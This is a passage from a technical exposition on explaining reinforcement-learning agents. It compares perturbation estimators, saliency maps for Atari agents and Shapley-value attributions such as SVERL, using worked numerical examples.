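The difference in return is the same for every pixel, and only the sign in the denominator varies. Fu also describes a *random directions* estimator, which multiplies by $\Delta_i$ instead of dividing by it. The two estimators are identical when the shifts are random signs. Multiplying also works with normally distributed shifts, whereas dividing by a normal draw close to zero would make the estimate very large.

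The drawback appears even in a game without any randomness. Suppose the return responds linearly to the pixels, with slope $g_j$ for pixel $j$. The difference in return is then $2c\sum_j g_j\Delta_j$, and the estimate for pixel $i$ becomes

$$g_i + \sum_{j\neq i} g_j\,\Delta_j\Delta_i.$$

The first term is the correct answer. The second adds up the effects of all the other pixels, each with a random sign, so it averages to zero, but its variance is the sum of their squared slopes. The estimate for a pixel the agent ignores is therefore as noisy as the estimate for a pixel on the ball. Averaging over $K$ directions divides the variance by $K$.

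For example, suppose 100 pixels each have a slope of 1 point per unit of brightness and the other 28,124 have a slope of zero. With one direction, each pixel's estimate has a standard deviation of about 10. After 1,000 directions this falls to 0.32, and about 50 of the important pixels and 22 of the others have estimates above 1. After 10,000 directions, which take only 20,000 rollouts, the standard deviation is 0.1 and the two groups are clearly separated. But the remaining errors add up over large areas. The total estimate for a background of 10,000 pixels with no effect has a standard deviation of 10 points, as much as ten of the important pixels together.

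Lam and colleagues prove that the worst-case error of simultaneous perturbation has no upper limit unless the analyst knows something about the size of the gradient. Steeper slopes elsewhere in the image always mean more noise for each pixel. For normally distributed directions, Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, give the exact error on a linear function without noise. With $n$ inputs and $N$ directions, the expected squared error of the whole gradient is

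$$\frac{n+1}{N}\,\|g\|^2,$$

where $\|g\|^2$ is the sum of the squared slopes. An analyst who reported zero for every pixel would have a squared error of $\|g\|^2$. Random directions do no better than that until there are more than 28,225 of them. An error of 10% takes about 2.8 million directions, or 5.6 million rollouts if each direction uses two. In a simulation with 32 inputs and 128 directions, the relative error was below one half only about half the time.

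Berahas and colleagues conclude that random directions have no advantage over finite differences in the setting they study, where the errors in each measured value have a known bound. Random directions do have an advantage in a game with a noisy score, because the same rollouts can be used to estimate every pixel's effect. In the earlier example, noise in the return gives each estimate a standard deviation of 35 per pair, and changing the other pixels at the same time contributes a standard deviation of only 10. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 for every pixel then takes about 270,000 rollouts in total, compared with 7 billion for one pixel at a time. But using fewer rollouts this way requires shifting every pixel by 0.1 at once, which covers the screen in static, whereas the same shift to a single pixel is hardly visible. If the return doesn't respond linearly to that much static, the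 estimate is biased.

Choosing the directions so that any two pixels move the same way exactly half the time removes the noise from the other pixels, because their effects on each other's estimates cancel. Random signs achieve this only approximately. With two pixels, the patterns (+, +) and (+, −) do it exactly. The first measures $g_1+g_2$ and the second $g_1-g_2$, so their average is $g_1$. A set of 32,768 such patterns covers all 28,224 pixels and takes 65,536 rollouts. Berahas and colleagues prove that these *orthogonal* directions are as accurate as one-sided finite differences. Lam and Zhang (2021), in *Distributionally Constrained Black-Box Stochastic Gradient Estimation and Optimization*, describe them as a compromise between single-input and random changes.

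Lam and Zhang study inputs that must stay within limits. Their inputs are probabilities, which cannot be negative, so sometimes only an upward or only a downward change is possible, and the usual cancellation of errors fails. Pixels have the same problem, because much of an Atari screen is black and a black pixel cannot get darker. An agent's network could process a negative brightness, but no game produces one.

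### Noise on the input gives another score function

Random directions also follow from the score function, if we put the randomness in what the agent sees instead of in what it does. Suppose the agent sees $x = o + \sigma u$, where each component of $u$ is an independent standard normal draw. The derivative of the log-density of $x$ with respect to $o$ is $(x-o)/\sigma^2$, which equals $u/\sigma$. The score-function estimator is therefore

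$$G\,\frac{u}{\sigma}.$$

This is an unbiased estimate of how the expected return of the agent with noisy vision changes with $o$. Subtracting the return from a run with the unaltered picture gives a finite difference along the random direction $u$. Without that subtraction, the variance grows without bound as $\sigma$ shrinks.

The score function for randomised agents needed the derivative of the policy's action probabilities. Here the derivative comes from the added noise, so the method also works for agents that always take the same action for the same input. The analyst doesn't need to know anything about the agent's network.

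As with the robot's throw at the wall, the result depends on the amount of noise. The warehouse controller with a fixed threshold of 25 has a slope of zero at a reading of 20. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 units changes that slope to about −€7 per unit, while noise of 1 unit leaves it almost exactly zero. With the larger noise, integrating the slope between readings of 30 and 20 gives €98 instead of the true €144. The noisy controller makes the wrong choice on 16% of days at either reading, so the difference between the readings has less effect.

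### Restarting from a saved state

The 2012 software can save and restore the console's memory, registers and counters. Every rollout can therefore start from the same moment in a game, provided the analyst also restores the agent's recent frames and any memory it has. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) notes that in almost all games, the same actions from the same starting point lead to the same outcome.

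Most of the 56,448 rollouts are unnecessary for a deterministic agent, because if it chooses the same action after a pixel has changed and sees unaltered screens from then on, the two games are identical. The analyst can first pass every altered picture through the agent's network, which requires no play, and run the game only when the action changes. The joystick has 18 possible actions, so an altered input that affects one decision can lead to at most 18 different futures. Eighteen rollouts therefore give the returns for every possible change to the 28,224 numbers, including all the noisy pictures in the previous estimator. This is the sum over actions from the section on randomised agents, with the 18 returns in place of the $Q$ values.

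The shortcut is less effective if the agent also uses earlier screens to choose its actions. If each input contains four screens, an altered screen appears in four consecutive inputs and can affect four actions. With 18 possible actions at each step, that allows up to $18^4$ = 104,976 sequences, though an agent would probably choose only a few of them. In a recurrent network, the alteration can keep affecting actions indefinitely.

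In a deterministic game, an agent can also play well by memorising a sequence of actions and ignoring the screen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* notes that such agents have matched the best scores of their time. The pixels have no effect on these agents' actions. To discourage this, the paper recommends *sticky actions*, where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

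Two paired runs quickly diverge once their actions differ. If Ms. Pac-Man turns left instead of right, the ghosts move elsewhere, the next screen looks different, and the agent may choose different actions from then on. After that, common random numbers help little. Suppose the remaining score has a standard deviation of 200 points and misreading a screen lowers it by 20 points on average. If the two games become unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 283 points, and getting the standard error down to 5 points requires 3,200 pairs.

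This problem is easy to miss in a fully deterministic game, because repeating a pair of games gives the same difference every time. Altering the screen might appear to lower the score by 400 points, but it might have raised the score by 300 if the game had started one frame later. To estimate an expected return, the analyst has to average over some source of variation, such as sticky actions. Stopping both games after a few hundred frames reduces the noise but misses any later effect.

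### What saliency maps measure

Researchers usually explain Atari agents with *saliency maps*, which colour the parts of a screen that seem to matter most to the agent. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make them by blurring a small region of the current frame and passing it through the network again. They compare the network's *logits*, the numbers it converts into action probabilities, before and after the blur. If $z$ and $z'$ are the two lists of logits, the saliency of the region is

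$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|z - z'\|^2.$$

Greydanus and colleagues repeat this for every fifth pixel across and down an 80 by 80 frame, which gives 256 positions. A second map uses the squared change in the network's prediction of the return. They compare the change in the logits to a finite difference along the direction of the blur. They don't continue the game from the blurred frames, so neither map measures a change in actual return.

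Squaring the change removes its sign, so a feature that helps the agent looks the same as one that misleads it. Logits can also change a lot without affecting what the agent does. If a blur raises one of two logits enough to take the probability of firing from 99.9% to 99.99%, the saliency is about 2.7. Another blur might lower that logit by 0.2 and take the probability from 52.5% to 47.5%, which changes the preferred action but gives a saliency of only 0.02.

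Some methods measure changes in $Q$ values instead. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares four ways of altering the picture, including one that covers it with many random masks, and records how much the network's $Q$ value for an action falls. The $Q$ value is still the network's prediction, not a measured return. Accordingly, Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) classify saliency maps as explanations of a single decision in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*.

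An analyst could make a similar map from returns by playing on from each of the 256 blurred frames and from the original. With 3,200 rollouts of 1,000 frames from each, that makes about 820,000 rollouts. They would take 38 hours at 6,000 frames a second or under five minutes at three million, again excluding the time to run the agent's network. This is practical for a few important moments but not for every frame of an episode.

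Playing on could also test explanations based on saliency maps. Greydanus and colleagues describe a Pong agent that wins with a shot its opponent cannot return. Just before this shot, the map highlights the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. They infer that the agent relies on the game's determinism and doesn't need to watch the ball closely. An analyst could test this by erasing the ball from those frames and counting how often the agent still wins the point.

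### Changing the displayed score in Amidar

Researchers have seldom run such tests. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. All 46 claims treated bright regions as a sign of what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also explained the agent's behaviour. Only three had further experimental evidence.

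Their own most informative experiment uses Amidar, a maze game in which the player fills in paths while avoiding enemies. The score at the edge of the screen was often as salient as the player's own figure. One possible explanation is that the agent used the score to keep track of where it was in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the score in four ways:

| Manipulation | What happened to the score |
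|---|---|
| Intermittent reset | Went back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Random | Changed to a number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps |
| Fixed | Stayed at one number from 0 to 200 |
| Decreasing | Started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 at every step |

They recorded return and saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaging 50 samples. Return differed from normal play in all four cases, usually because the agent died early, and the agent performed worse when the score jumped about. But the saliency of the score changed over time in almost the same way as in normal play. For maps made by masking whole objects, the correlation between the change in return and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8% of the variation. For maps made by blurring, the correlations were between −0.10 and −0.02.

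The paper describes all but one of the object-map correlations as statistically insignificant, but its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Those p-values are doubtful because they seem to treat 1,000 successive steps as independent observations. After the agent died, Atrey and colleagues set saliency to zero and held the return constant, so some of the correlation may reflect deaths. The main finding doesn't depend on significance, since all the correlations are weak.

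The maps correctly highlighted the score, since changing it did change the return, but they didn't show how much each change would matter. If the displayed score influences nothing else in the game, the experiment comes close to directly measuring the score's effect on the return through the policy. However, it altered the score throughout the run, so it doesn't give the effect of a single observation.

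In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball. Saliency maps had shown bright regions around a gap in the wall, and people took this to mean that the agent aims at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues moved the whole brick pattern sideways. The gap became less salient when it moved left and more salient when it moved right, so the explanation doesn't hold for tunnels in general. In another Amidar experiment, moving enemies closer to the player or further away hardly changed their salience.

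### Pictures the game would never draw

Atrey and colleagues distinguish between changing pixels and changing the game. A *distortion*, such as blurring, alters the picture but not the state of the game. A *semantics-preserving* intervention changes the state but not the idea being tested. For example, moving a wall of bricks sideways still leaves a tunnel in it. A *fat-hand* intervention (the term comes from research on causation) also alters something the researcher meant to keep constant.

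They prefer to change the state because the game then draws a picture that could really occur. A network isn't trained on distorted pictures, so we may learn little from its response to them about how it normally plays. Greydanus and colleagues are similarly concerned that moving an image along its gradient tends to make it less realistic, and that covering a region with a grey square adds new edges and colours. They blur the region instead, to remove information without adding any. But a blurred ball is still roughly in the right place, so if the agent needs only a rough position, blurring will make the ball look unimportant even though the agent would lose without it.

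Playing on from a distorted picture doesn't solve this problem. If covering the ball with a grey square lowers the agent's score by 50 points, that is the correct effect of showing the square, but the loss might come from the square's sharp edges rather than the missing ball. In that case, an attribution that credits the ball with 50 points would match the experiment but misrepresent the ball's effect. Integrated gradients with a black screen as the reference input has the same problem, because it uses a series of dimmed pictures that the game never shows.

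Changing the game's state, unlike changing only the observation, can also affect the return through the game itself. If an analyst moves the ball in Breakout closer to the paddle, the agent sees the ball in a new place, and the ball also becomes easier to reach.

With saved states, an analyst could avoid both problems by using two copies of the game. They would move the ball in one copy and show the resulting screen to an agent playing the other, where the ball has not moved. The agent would see a natural picture, and the true state would stay the same. If the agent receives four screens, the ball's movement must be consistent across all four. The analyst also needs to know which numbers in memory control the ball. Atrey and colleagues used ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games that makes such details easy to change. The two-copy method measures the effect of objects and their positions,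 which people usually want to know, but it doesn't give a separate number for each pixel.

### Recent measurements of lost return

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) accept much of this criticism but argue that saliency maps remain useful if researchers add up the saliency of each object, compare agents under controlled conditions and test the agents' behaviour. They trained agents on Breakout with four learning algorithms and measured the share of total saliency that fell on the bricks. It was about 60% for DQN and QR-DQN, which learn $Q$ values, and about 20% for A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly.

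They then changed the colour of the bricks and had ten agents per algorithm play ten episodes each. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all of their return at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. As a control, the researchers recoloured the score and part of the wall, which covered a similar number of pixels and received little saliency. This had no measurable effect on any of the algorithms. Maps made in three other ways also showed that DQN and QR-DQN relied heavily on the bricks.

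Here saliency correctly indicated which agents would fail, but its percentages don't translate into shares of the return. A saliency share of 60% went with a loss of nearly all the return, and a share of 20% with almost no loss. The test also measures only dependence on the bricks' colour, because their positions remained visible, so an agent that relies on those positions could still do well.

In a second experiment, Beylier and colleagues built versions of Pong with two balls and different rewards for hitting them. They gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach only one of the balls. The agents mostly chose the ball with the higher saliency, and swapping the balls' colours didn't change this. In one version the second ball earned nothing, but the saliency maps showed that agents still gave it some attention, and they sometimes played it.

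*ARB4WM* (2026) tests agents that learn a model of their environment, using simulated control tasks instead of Atari games. It measures how much return the agents lose when an attacker makes small changes to their observations, chosen to do the most damage. These losses show how easily someone could mislead an agent, but not how much the original picture contributed to its return. For one task, in which a jointed arm reaches for a target, the paper also shows saliency maps made by covering parts of a single frame.

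Atrey and colleagues recommend saliency maps for exploring, as long as an experiment follows. Greydanus and colleagues, for example, trained agents on frames with a few added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert player's most likely move. People without expertise in machine learning could tell from the saliency maps that these agents were playing well for the wrong reasons. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a comparison between an agent's maps and records of where human players looked. The two became more similar as the agent learned, and the remaining differences helped to explain some of its failures. In both cases, an analyst can use the map to choose which part of the screen to alter, then measure the change in score.

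## Road signs and Mastermind: dividing expected return among features

An analyst can measure what one part of an observation is worth on its own by altering it and playing on. Doing this for every part doesn't always divide up the return, because parts can overlap. If two gauges carry the same information, hiding either one may not change the return, while hiding both may reduce it drastically. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, handle such overlaps using a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of teamwork. They call their approach SVERL and develop it further in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). SVERL divides expected return itself and requires runs of the environment but no derivatives.

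A *feature* here is one number or symbol in the observation, such as a coordinate or a clue. SVERL hides features from the agent without changing the true state, so it measures their effect on expected return through the policy.

### Sharing out a vote

Suppose a 100-seat parliament has two parties with 49 seats each and a third with 2, and a vote needs 51 to pass. No party can win alone, but any two can. We can measure each party's contribution by adding the parties to a coalition one at a time, in every possible order. The party that joins second always turns a defeat into a win, and the other two change nothing. Each party comes second in two of the six orders, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with only 2 seats.

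This average is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Let $v(C)$ be what a coalition $C$ achieves, and let $F$ be the set of all $n$ players. Player $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C\cup\{i\}) - v(C)\big].$$

The term in brackets is what player $i$ adds by joining $C$, and the fraction is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$.

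Shapley proved that this is the only rule that satisfies four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between everyone taking part and nobody taking part. This is the completeness condition for attributions.
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.
- **Symmetry:** two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
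- **Nullity:** a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.

Equal shares for everyone would satisfy all of these except nullity. (Beechey and colleagues describe nullity as a consequence of the other three, but equal shares are a counterexample.)

To explain an agent, we treat the features as the players. A coalition $C$ is a set of features that the agent can see, and $v(C)$ is the quantity we want to explain when the agent sees only those features.

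### Two junctions

Beechey and colleagues distinguish three things to explain. *Behaviour* is the probability that the agent picks a certain action. *Outcomes* are the results of its actions, which they measure by expected return. *Predictions* are estimates of that return, made by the agent or by an observer. Their main example shows that the same feature can get a different share of each.

A self-driving car follows road signs that give the direction and distance to its destination. At the first junction the sign points right and shows 10 miles, but the routes to the left and right are equally long. At the second junction the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a right turn takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Each move costs 1 point, and reaching the destination earns 10. Either turn at the first junction therefore has an expected return of 8. At the second junction, a left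 turn has an expected return of 9 and a right turn −1.

The shares depend on what the car does when it can see only part of the sign. Suppose one car follows the direction if it can see it and otherwise turns at random. Another car can work out the correct turn from either the direction or the distance, and turns at random only if it sees neither. These are their expected returns from the second junction:

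| What the car can see | Car that uses only the direction | Car that can use either clue |
|---|---|---|
| Direction and distance | 9 | 9 |
| Direction only | 9 | 9 |
| Distance only | 4 | 9 |
| Neither | 4 | 4 |
| **Share of the direction** | **5** | **2.5** |
| **Share of the distance** | **0** | **2.5** |

The 4 is the average of 9 and −1. For the car that uses only the direction, revealing the direction adds 5 points whether or not the distance is already visible, so the direction gets all 5. For the other car, the first clue revealed adds 5 points and the second adds nothing. Each clue comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 2.5.

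At the first junction, both features get a zero share of the return for both cars, because a left turn is just as good as a right turn. The sign still determines which way the car turns. For the car that uses only the direction, seeing the arrow raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the direction gets a 0.5 share of the behaviour.

For predictions, suppose an observer knows that the car passes each junction equally often. Before reading the sign, the observer expects a return of 8.5, the average of 8 and 9. Either part of the first sign alone lowers this to 8, so the two parts split the change of −0.5 equally and each gets −0.25. At the second junction, each part gets +0.25. The sign at the first junction therefore lowers the predicted return but has no effect on the actual return. Attributions computed from a value network, like the gradients discussed earlier, explain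 predictions.

The contrast is starker in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so the predicted return is zero on every board and every square gets a zero share of the prediction. On one board, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent must block. Beechey and colleagues find that those two marks get the largest shares of the outcome, because an agent that couldn't see them would probably lose.

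A feature's shares of the outcome and the prediction can also have opposite signs. In a small version of Mastermind, the agent has three guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs, and each wrong guess costs a point. The code is AB and the agent guesses AA. The clue is one, meaning that one letter is in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. This clue gets a large positive share of the outcome because it helps the agent choose its next guess. It gets a large negative share of the prediction because a clue of zero would have left only BB.

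### What an agent does when it cannot see a feature

Most agents have no rule for handling missing features, so the analyst has to supply one. Beechey and colleagues consider retraining an agent for every set of visible features, but a retrained agent might behave quite differently from the one they want to explain. They also consider replacing each hidden feature with a special symbol, but an agent trained without the symbol would not have learned to treat it as missing information.

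Their own choice is to average over states that look the same. If $s_C$ stands for the visible features of state $s$, the agent picks action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_C(a\mid s) = \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(a\mid s'),$$

where $p(s'\mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when the visible features have these values. In practice, the analyst picks a random recorded moment that matches on the visible features and lets the agent act as it would have acted then. Among all policies that use only the visible features, this one is closest to the original in mean squared error.

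This choice can give credit to a feature that the agent never reads. In the records, the direction and the distance each identify the junction, so a car with only the distance visible always finds a matching moment from the correct junction and takes the correct turn. Both features then get 2.5 at the second junction, even if the car's program ignores the distance. The shares would be the same for a program that read only the distance, since the two programs act identically at every junction the car visits.

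The alternative is to fill in each hidden feature from a random recorded moment, whether or not that moment matches the visible features. If the direction is hidden, the program receives a left arrow half the time and a right arrow half the time, and the expected return is 4. The direction gets 5 and the distance gets zero. These numbers agree with what would happen if someone repainted the sign, because a different distance would not change this car's route.

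Janzing and colleagues defended this second approach for prediction models, using the example of a function that ignores one of two identical inputs. Beechey and colleagues mostly use the first, for two reasons. Random filling produces combinations that never occur, such as a left arrow with 10 miles, and the agent's response to those may be meaningless. They also argue that trained networks usually rely on every input to some degree, so features with exactly zero influence are rare. The impossible combinations are a real problem, much like the grey squares on Atari screens. But an attribution that is the same whether a program reads the arrow or the mileage does not faithfully attribute the effect through the policy.

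Matching also becomes uninformative when features are very precise. Suppose an agent has ten sensors and no reading ever occurs twice in the records. Any one reading then identifies the exact moment, so the agent acts normally whenever at least one sensor is visible. All ten sensors get equal shares, regardless of how the agent uses them. A model that treats similar readings as matches avoids this, but the shares then depend on how the model measures similarity.

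### Hiding a feature once, at every visit, or everywhere

To explain outcomes, Beechey and colleagues hide features only in the state of interest. The agent observes all features in every other state, so any change in return comes from what it did in the state with hidden features. This resembles $J(d)$, where someone alters the observation at a single step, but SVERL hides the features every time the agent visits the state, and an agent missing those features may revisit it many times.

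One of their gridworlds shows how much this matters. The agent starts in one of two squares, side by side. From the right-hand square, the exit is three steps north. The left-hand square has a wall to the north, so the agent must first go east. A step costs 1 point, walking into a wall also costs 1 and leaves the agent where it was, and the exit earns 10. The features are the agent's coordinates, $x$ and $y$. In the left-hand square, the agent with hidden features mostly goes north, because north is the right move everywhere else it goes. The last column is a new calculation, in which the features are hidden for one step only:

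| Visible in the left-hand square | Chance of going east | Return if hidden at every visit | Return if hidden for one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ only | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| $y$ only | 1/3 | 4 | 5.33 |
| Neither | 1/7 | 0 | 5.14 |
| **Share of $x$** | | **4** | **0.76** |
| **Share of $y$** | | **2** | **0.10** |

An agent that sees neither coordinate needs seven attempts on average to leave the square, which brings its return down to zero. If it is blind for only one step, it hits the wall at most once. The total to divide falls from 6 points to 0.86, and $x$ goes from being twice as important as $y$ to eight times. An analyst who wants to explain one observation at one moment should therefore use the one-step version.

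In the right-hand square, the $y$ coordinate gets a negative share, −0.17, because partial information can make an agent worse off. Without any coordinates, the agent correctly goes north six times out of seven. With only the $y$ coordinate, which places it in the bottom row, it could also be in the left-hand square, so it goes north only two times out of three.

The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides features in every state and then averages over the states the agent visits. In a gridworld with the same optimal moves, this gives $x$ a share of 1.43 and $y$ a share of 0.64. These shares could help someone decide which sensor to maintain, but they don't explain a particular step.

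### Removals instead of small changes

Shapley values compare the agent with and without a feature, so neither the policy nor the return has to be smooth. In the warehouse, the controller ordered 40 units whenever the gauge read below 25. Its derivative at a reading of 20 was zero, so the gauge's attribution under integrated gradients was also zero. Suppose half of all recorded readings are below 25. With the gauge hidden, the controller orders half the time, and the expected cost is €250, the average of €178 when it orders and €322 when it doesn't. With the actual reading of 20, it orders and the cost is €178, so the gauge's Shapley attribution is a saving of €72.

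The gauge's share is €72, half of the €144 that the reading was worth compared with a reference reading of 30. Both figures are correct, but they use different baselines. Hiding the gauge compares the actual reading with readings drawn from the records, half of which trigger an order. If 90% of readings were below 25, the gauge's share would fall to €14.40 with no change in the controller or the warehouse. Anyone who reports a Shapley value therefore has to report which records the hidden values came from.

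Removal also omits some information that a derivative provides. We can't tell from a share of €72 whether a reading of 21 would have led to the same order, or how close the controller was to its threshold.

For an agent without memory that chooses from a short list of actions, outcomes and behaviour have a simple relation. When the features are hidden for one step, the expected return is

$$v(C) = \sum_a \pi_C(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a).$$

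The $Q$ values don't depend on which features are visible, so by linearity the share of feature $i$ in the return is

$$\phi_i(\text{return}) = \sum_a Q(s,a)\;\phi_i(\text{probability of } a).$$

If both clues identify the second junction, each has a share of +0.25 in the probability of turning left there and −0.25 in the probability of turning right. The formula gives $9 \times 0.25 + (-1)\times(-0.25) = 2.5$, as before. At the first junction both $Q$ values are 8, so the two terms cancel. The formula is the same as the one for the derivative of $J(d)$, except that Shapley shares of the action probabilities replace their derivatives.

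### The cost

With $n$ features there are $2^n$ sets of visible features, which means 256 sets for 8 features, 65,536 for 16 and about 69 billion for 36. An exact calculation is infeasible for the 28,224 inputs of an Atari agent.

The number of rollouts need not grow that fast, because the same few $Q$ values can be used for every set of visible features. With four possible actions and a standard deviation of 5 points in the return, 10,000 rollouts (2,500 per action) reduce the standard error of each $Q$ value to 0.1 points. Only the work of computing action probabilities for every set of visible features grows exponentially, and that requires the policy and its records but not the environment.

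When there are many possible actions, or the features stay hidden over several visits, the analyst can sample instead. Beechey and colleagues outline a method that draws a random set of visible features and runs the agent twice, once with feature $i$ added to the set and once without it. Whenever the agent reaches the state in question, it acts as it would in a randomly drawn matching state. The difference between the two returns is an unbiased estimate of $\phi_i$ if the matching states come from the right distribution. With the same noise as before, a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,000 pairs of runs for each feature, and more if the feature's contribution varies a lot between sets. Eight features would need at least 80,000 rollouts, and 36 at least 360,000.

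The largest problem Beechey and colleagues studied was a 4 by 4 game of Minesweeper with two mines. It has 16 features and about 175,000 states, which they describe as the feasible limit of exact calculation. They used rollouts to estimate the expected returns. They examined two successive positions, and in both, the square that the agent opened in the first position had the largest share of the outcome. Several squares helped to locate the first mine, but only the number revealed in this square determined the position of the second.

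### Learned approximations in Mastermind

*Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) replaces the exact calculations with neural networks to explain larger games. Its method, FastSVERL, uses three networks to explain outcomes, each trained with the help of the one before.

One network predicts the agent's action probabilities when only some features are known. Its training input is a recorded state in which a random set of features has been overwritten with a value that never occurs, and its target is the agent's action probabilities in the original state. Many states look the same once some of their features are missing, so the best prediction is the average of the action probabilities over those states, which is exactly $\pi_C$.

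Another network predicts the expected return when the agent acts on this partial information. Even a game with 8 features and 53 states has $256 \times 53 = 13{,}568$ combinations of a state and a set of visible features, and each is a separate learning problem. FastSVERL trains a single network for all of them by including the state and the set of visible features among its inputs.

The last network outputs the shares. Its training looks for numbers $\phi_i$ that make

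$$\mathbb{E}_C\Big[\,v(C) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i\in C}\phi_i\Big]^2$$

as small as possible. In words, the shares of the visible features should come close to the gain from seeing those features. If the sets $C$ have suitable probabilities and the shares must add up to the total, the exact solution is the Shapley values. The network doesn't meet the second condition by itself, so a final correction spreads whatever is left over equally among the features. As with RUDDER, the shares then add up however inaccurate the networks are.

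Beechey and Şimşek tested outcomes on a Mastermind game with two guesses, 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough for an exact calculation. After training, all three networks had a mean squared error below 0.01, averaged over 20 runs, so a typical error was below 0.1 points in a game where the return ranges from −2 to 1. This is accurate enough to pick out a decisive clue, but perhaps not to rank two minor ones. Errors also accumulated, with the later networks less accurate when they learned from approximate inputs than from exact ones.

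The evidence is weaker for larger games. In a version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, the researchers could check explanations of behaviour and predictions against exact values, but not explanations of outcomes. Their largest game has four-letter codes, six guesses, 36 features and at least 280 billion states. They trained networks for all three kinds of explanation on this game, and training stabilised after a similar number of updates as in games with 24 and 30 features. But they had no exact values to compare with, and a network can stabilise on wrong answers. They also have no proof that the network for expected returns converges, and they trained it for a fixed number of updates.

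For the largest game, the paper shows one explanation of the agent's behaviour. After four guesses, the entries with the most influence on the next move came from guesses two to four, which together show that the code consists of one B and three Cs. The first guess, which adds no further information, and the unused rows had little influence. This explanation is plausible, but it does not test the accuracy of the shares of return.

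Even in a game of this size, an analyst could check the middle network's individual predictions. They would choose one state and one set of visible features, play a few thousand games with the other features hidden, and compare the average return with the network's prediction. They would not need to evaluate the other 69 billion sets.

Beechey and Şimşek also found that they could replace the network that predicts the agent's actions by drawing one matching state at random each time they needed its output. For explanations of behaviour, this halved the training time and removed one source of error. For explanations of outcomes, it saved little, because most of the work is in learning the expected returns.

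### Shapley values for actions

Most other uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning explain something other than the return. Beechey and colleagues list earlier studies of traffic signals, drones and power grids that explain an agent's behaviour or predictions by applying SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values, to its policy or value network.

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extend the approach to Atari games and also explain behaviour. A neural network condenses the agent's last four screens into 16 numbers, and the Shapley values show how much each number contributes to the agent's choice of action. The researchers then train simple models, such as decision trees, to imitate the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, the trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the original agents. This shows that the trees imitate the agents well, but it is not evidence for the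 attributions, because the Shapley values were not used to train the trees.

The 16 numbers also have no names, so a large share for number 13 doesn't show which part of the screen mattered. One of the paper's two formulas averages the actions themselves. Beechey and colleagues reject this for agents that choose from a list, because joystick move 5 is not the average of moves 2 and 8. Averaging the probabilities of the moves avoids the problem.

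*BXRL* (2026) proposes keeping SVERL's method but replacing the expected return with a numerical measure of a behaviour people want to understand. It also points out that SVERL measures only how useful a feature is as information for decisions. A feature central to how the environment works can therefore get a share of zero, as the delivery van's fuel gauge would.

### Objections to Shapley values

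Critics of Shapley values have mostly written about prediction models, but several of their arguments apply here too. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic problem doesn't match what people want from an explanation, except in narrow settings where the values have a clear interpretation. SVERL is arguably such a setting, since every $v(C)$ is an expected return that can be measured by running the agent. The problem arises when the formula averages these returns into one number per feature.

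For example, suppose a robot earns 9 points with its camera and radio working, 7 with only the radio, 2 with only the camera and 4 with neither. The camera lowers the return by 2 if it is switched on first and raises it by 2 if it is switched on after the radio. These changes average to a Shapley value of zero, yet the robot would lose 2 points if the camera failed while the radio still worked. For the car that can use either clue, the Shapley values overstate the loss, because each clue gets 2.5 points but the car would lose nothing if one of them disappeared.

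*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that similar mismatches exist for exact Shapley values of prediction models. Some relevant features get zero, and some irrelevant ones get more than relevant ones. Roughly, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that is enough to fix the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that the mismatches can't be excused by saying that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, because supporters of Shapley values had promised that a feature with no influence on the prediction would get zero.

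The nullity condition guarantees a Shapley value of zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. A feature that matters in some coalitions can receive a nonzero value even if it is irrelevant to the prediction at hand. The mathematics is sound, but it is a mistake to read a Shapley value as the effect of losing one feature. An analyst who wants that effect can hide the feature and run the agent, which also takes much less computation.

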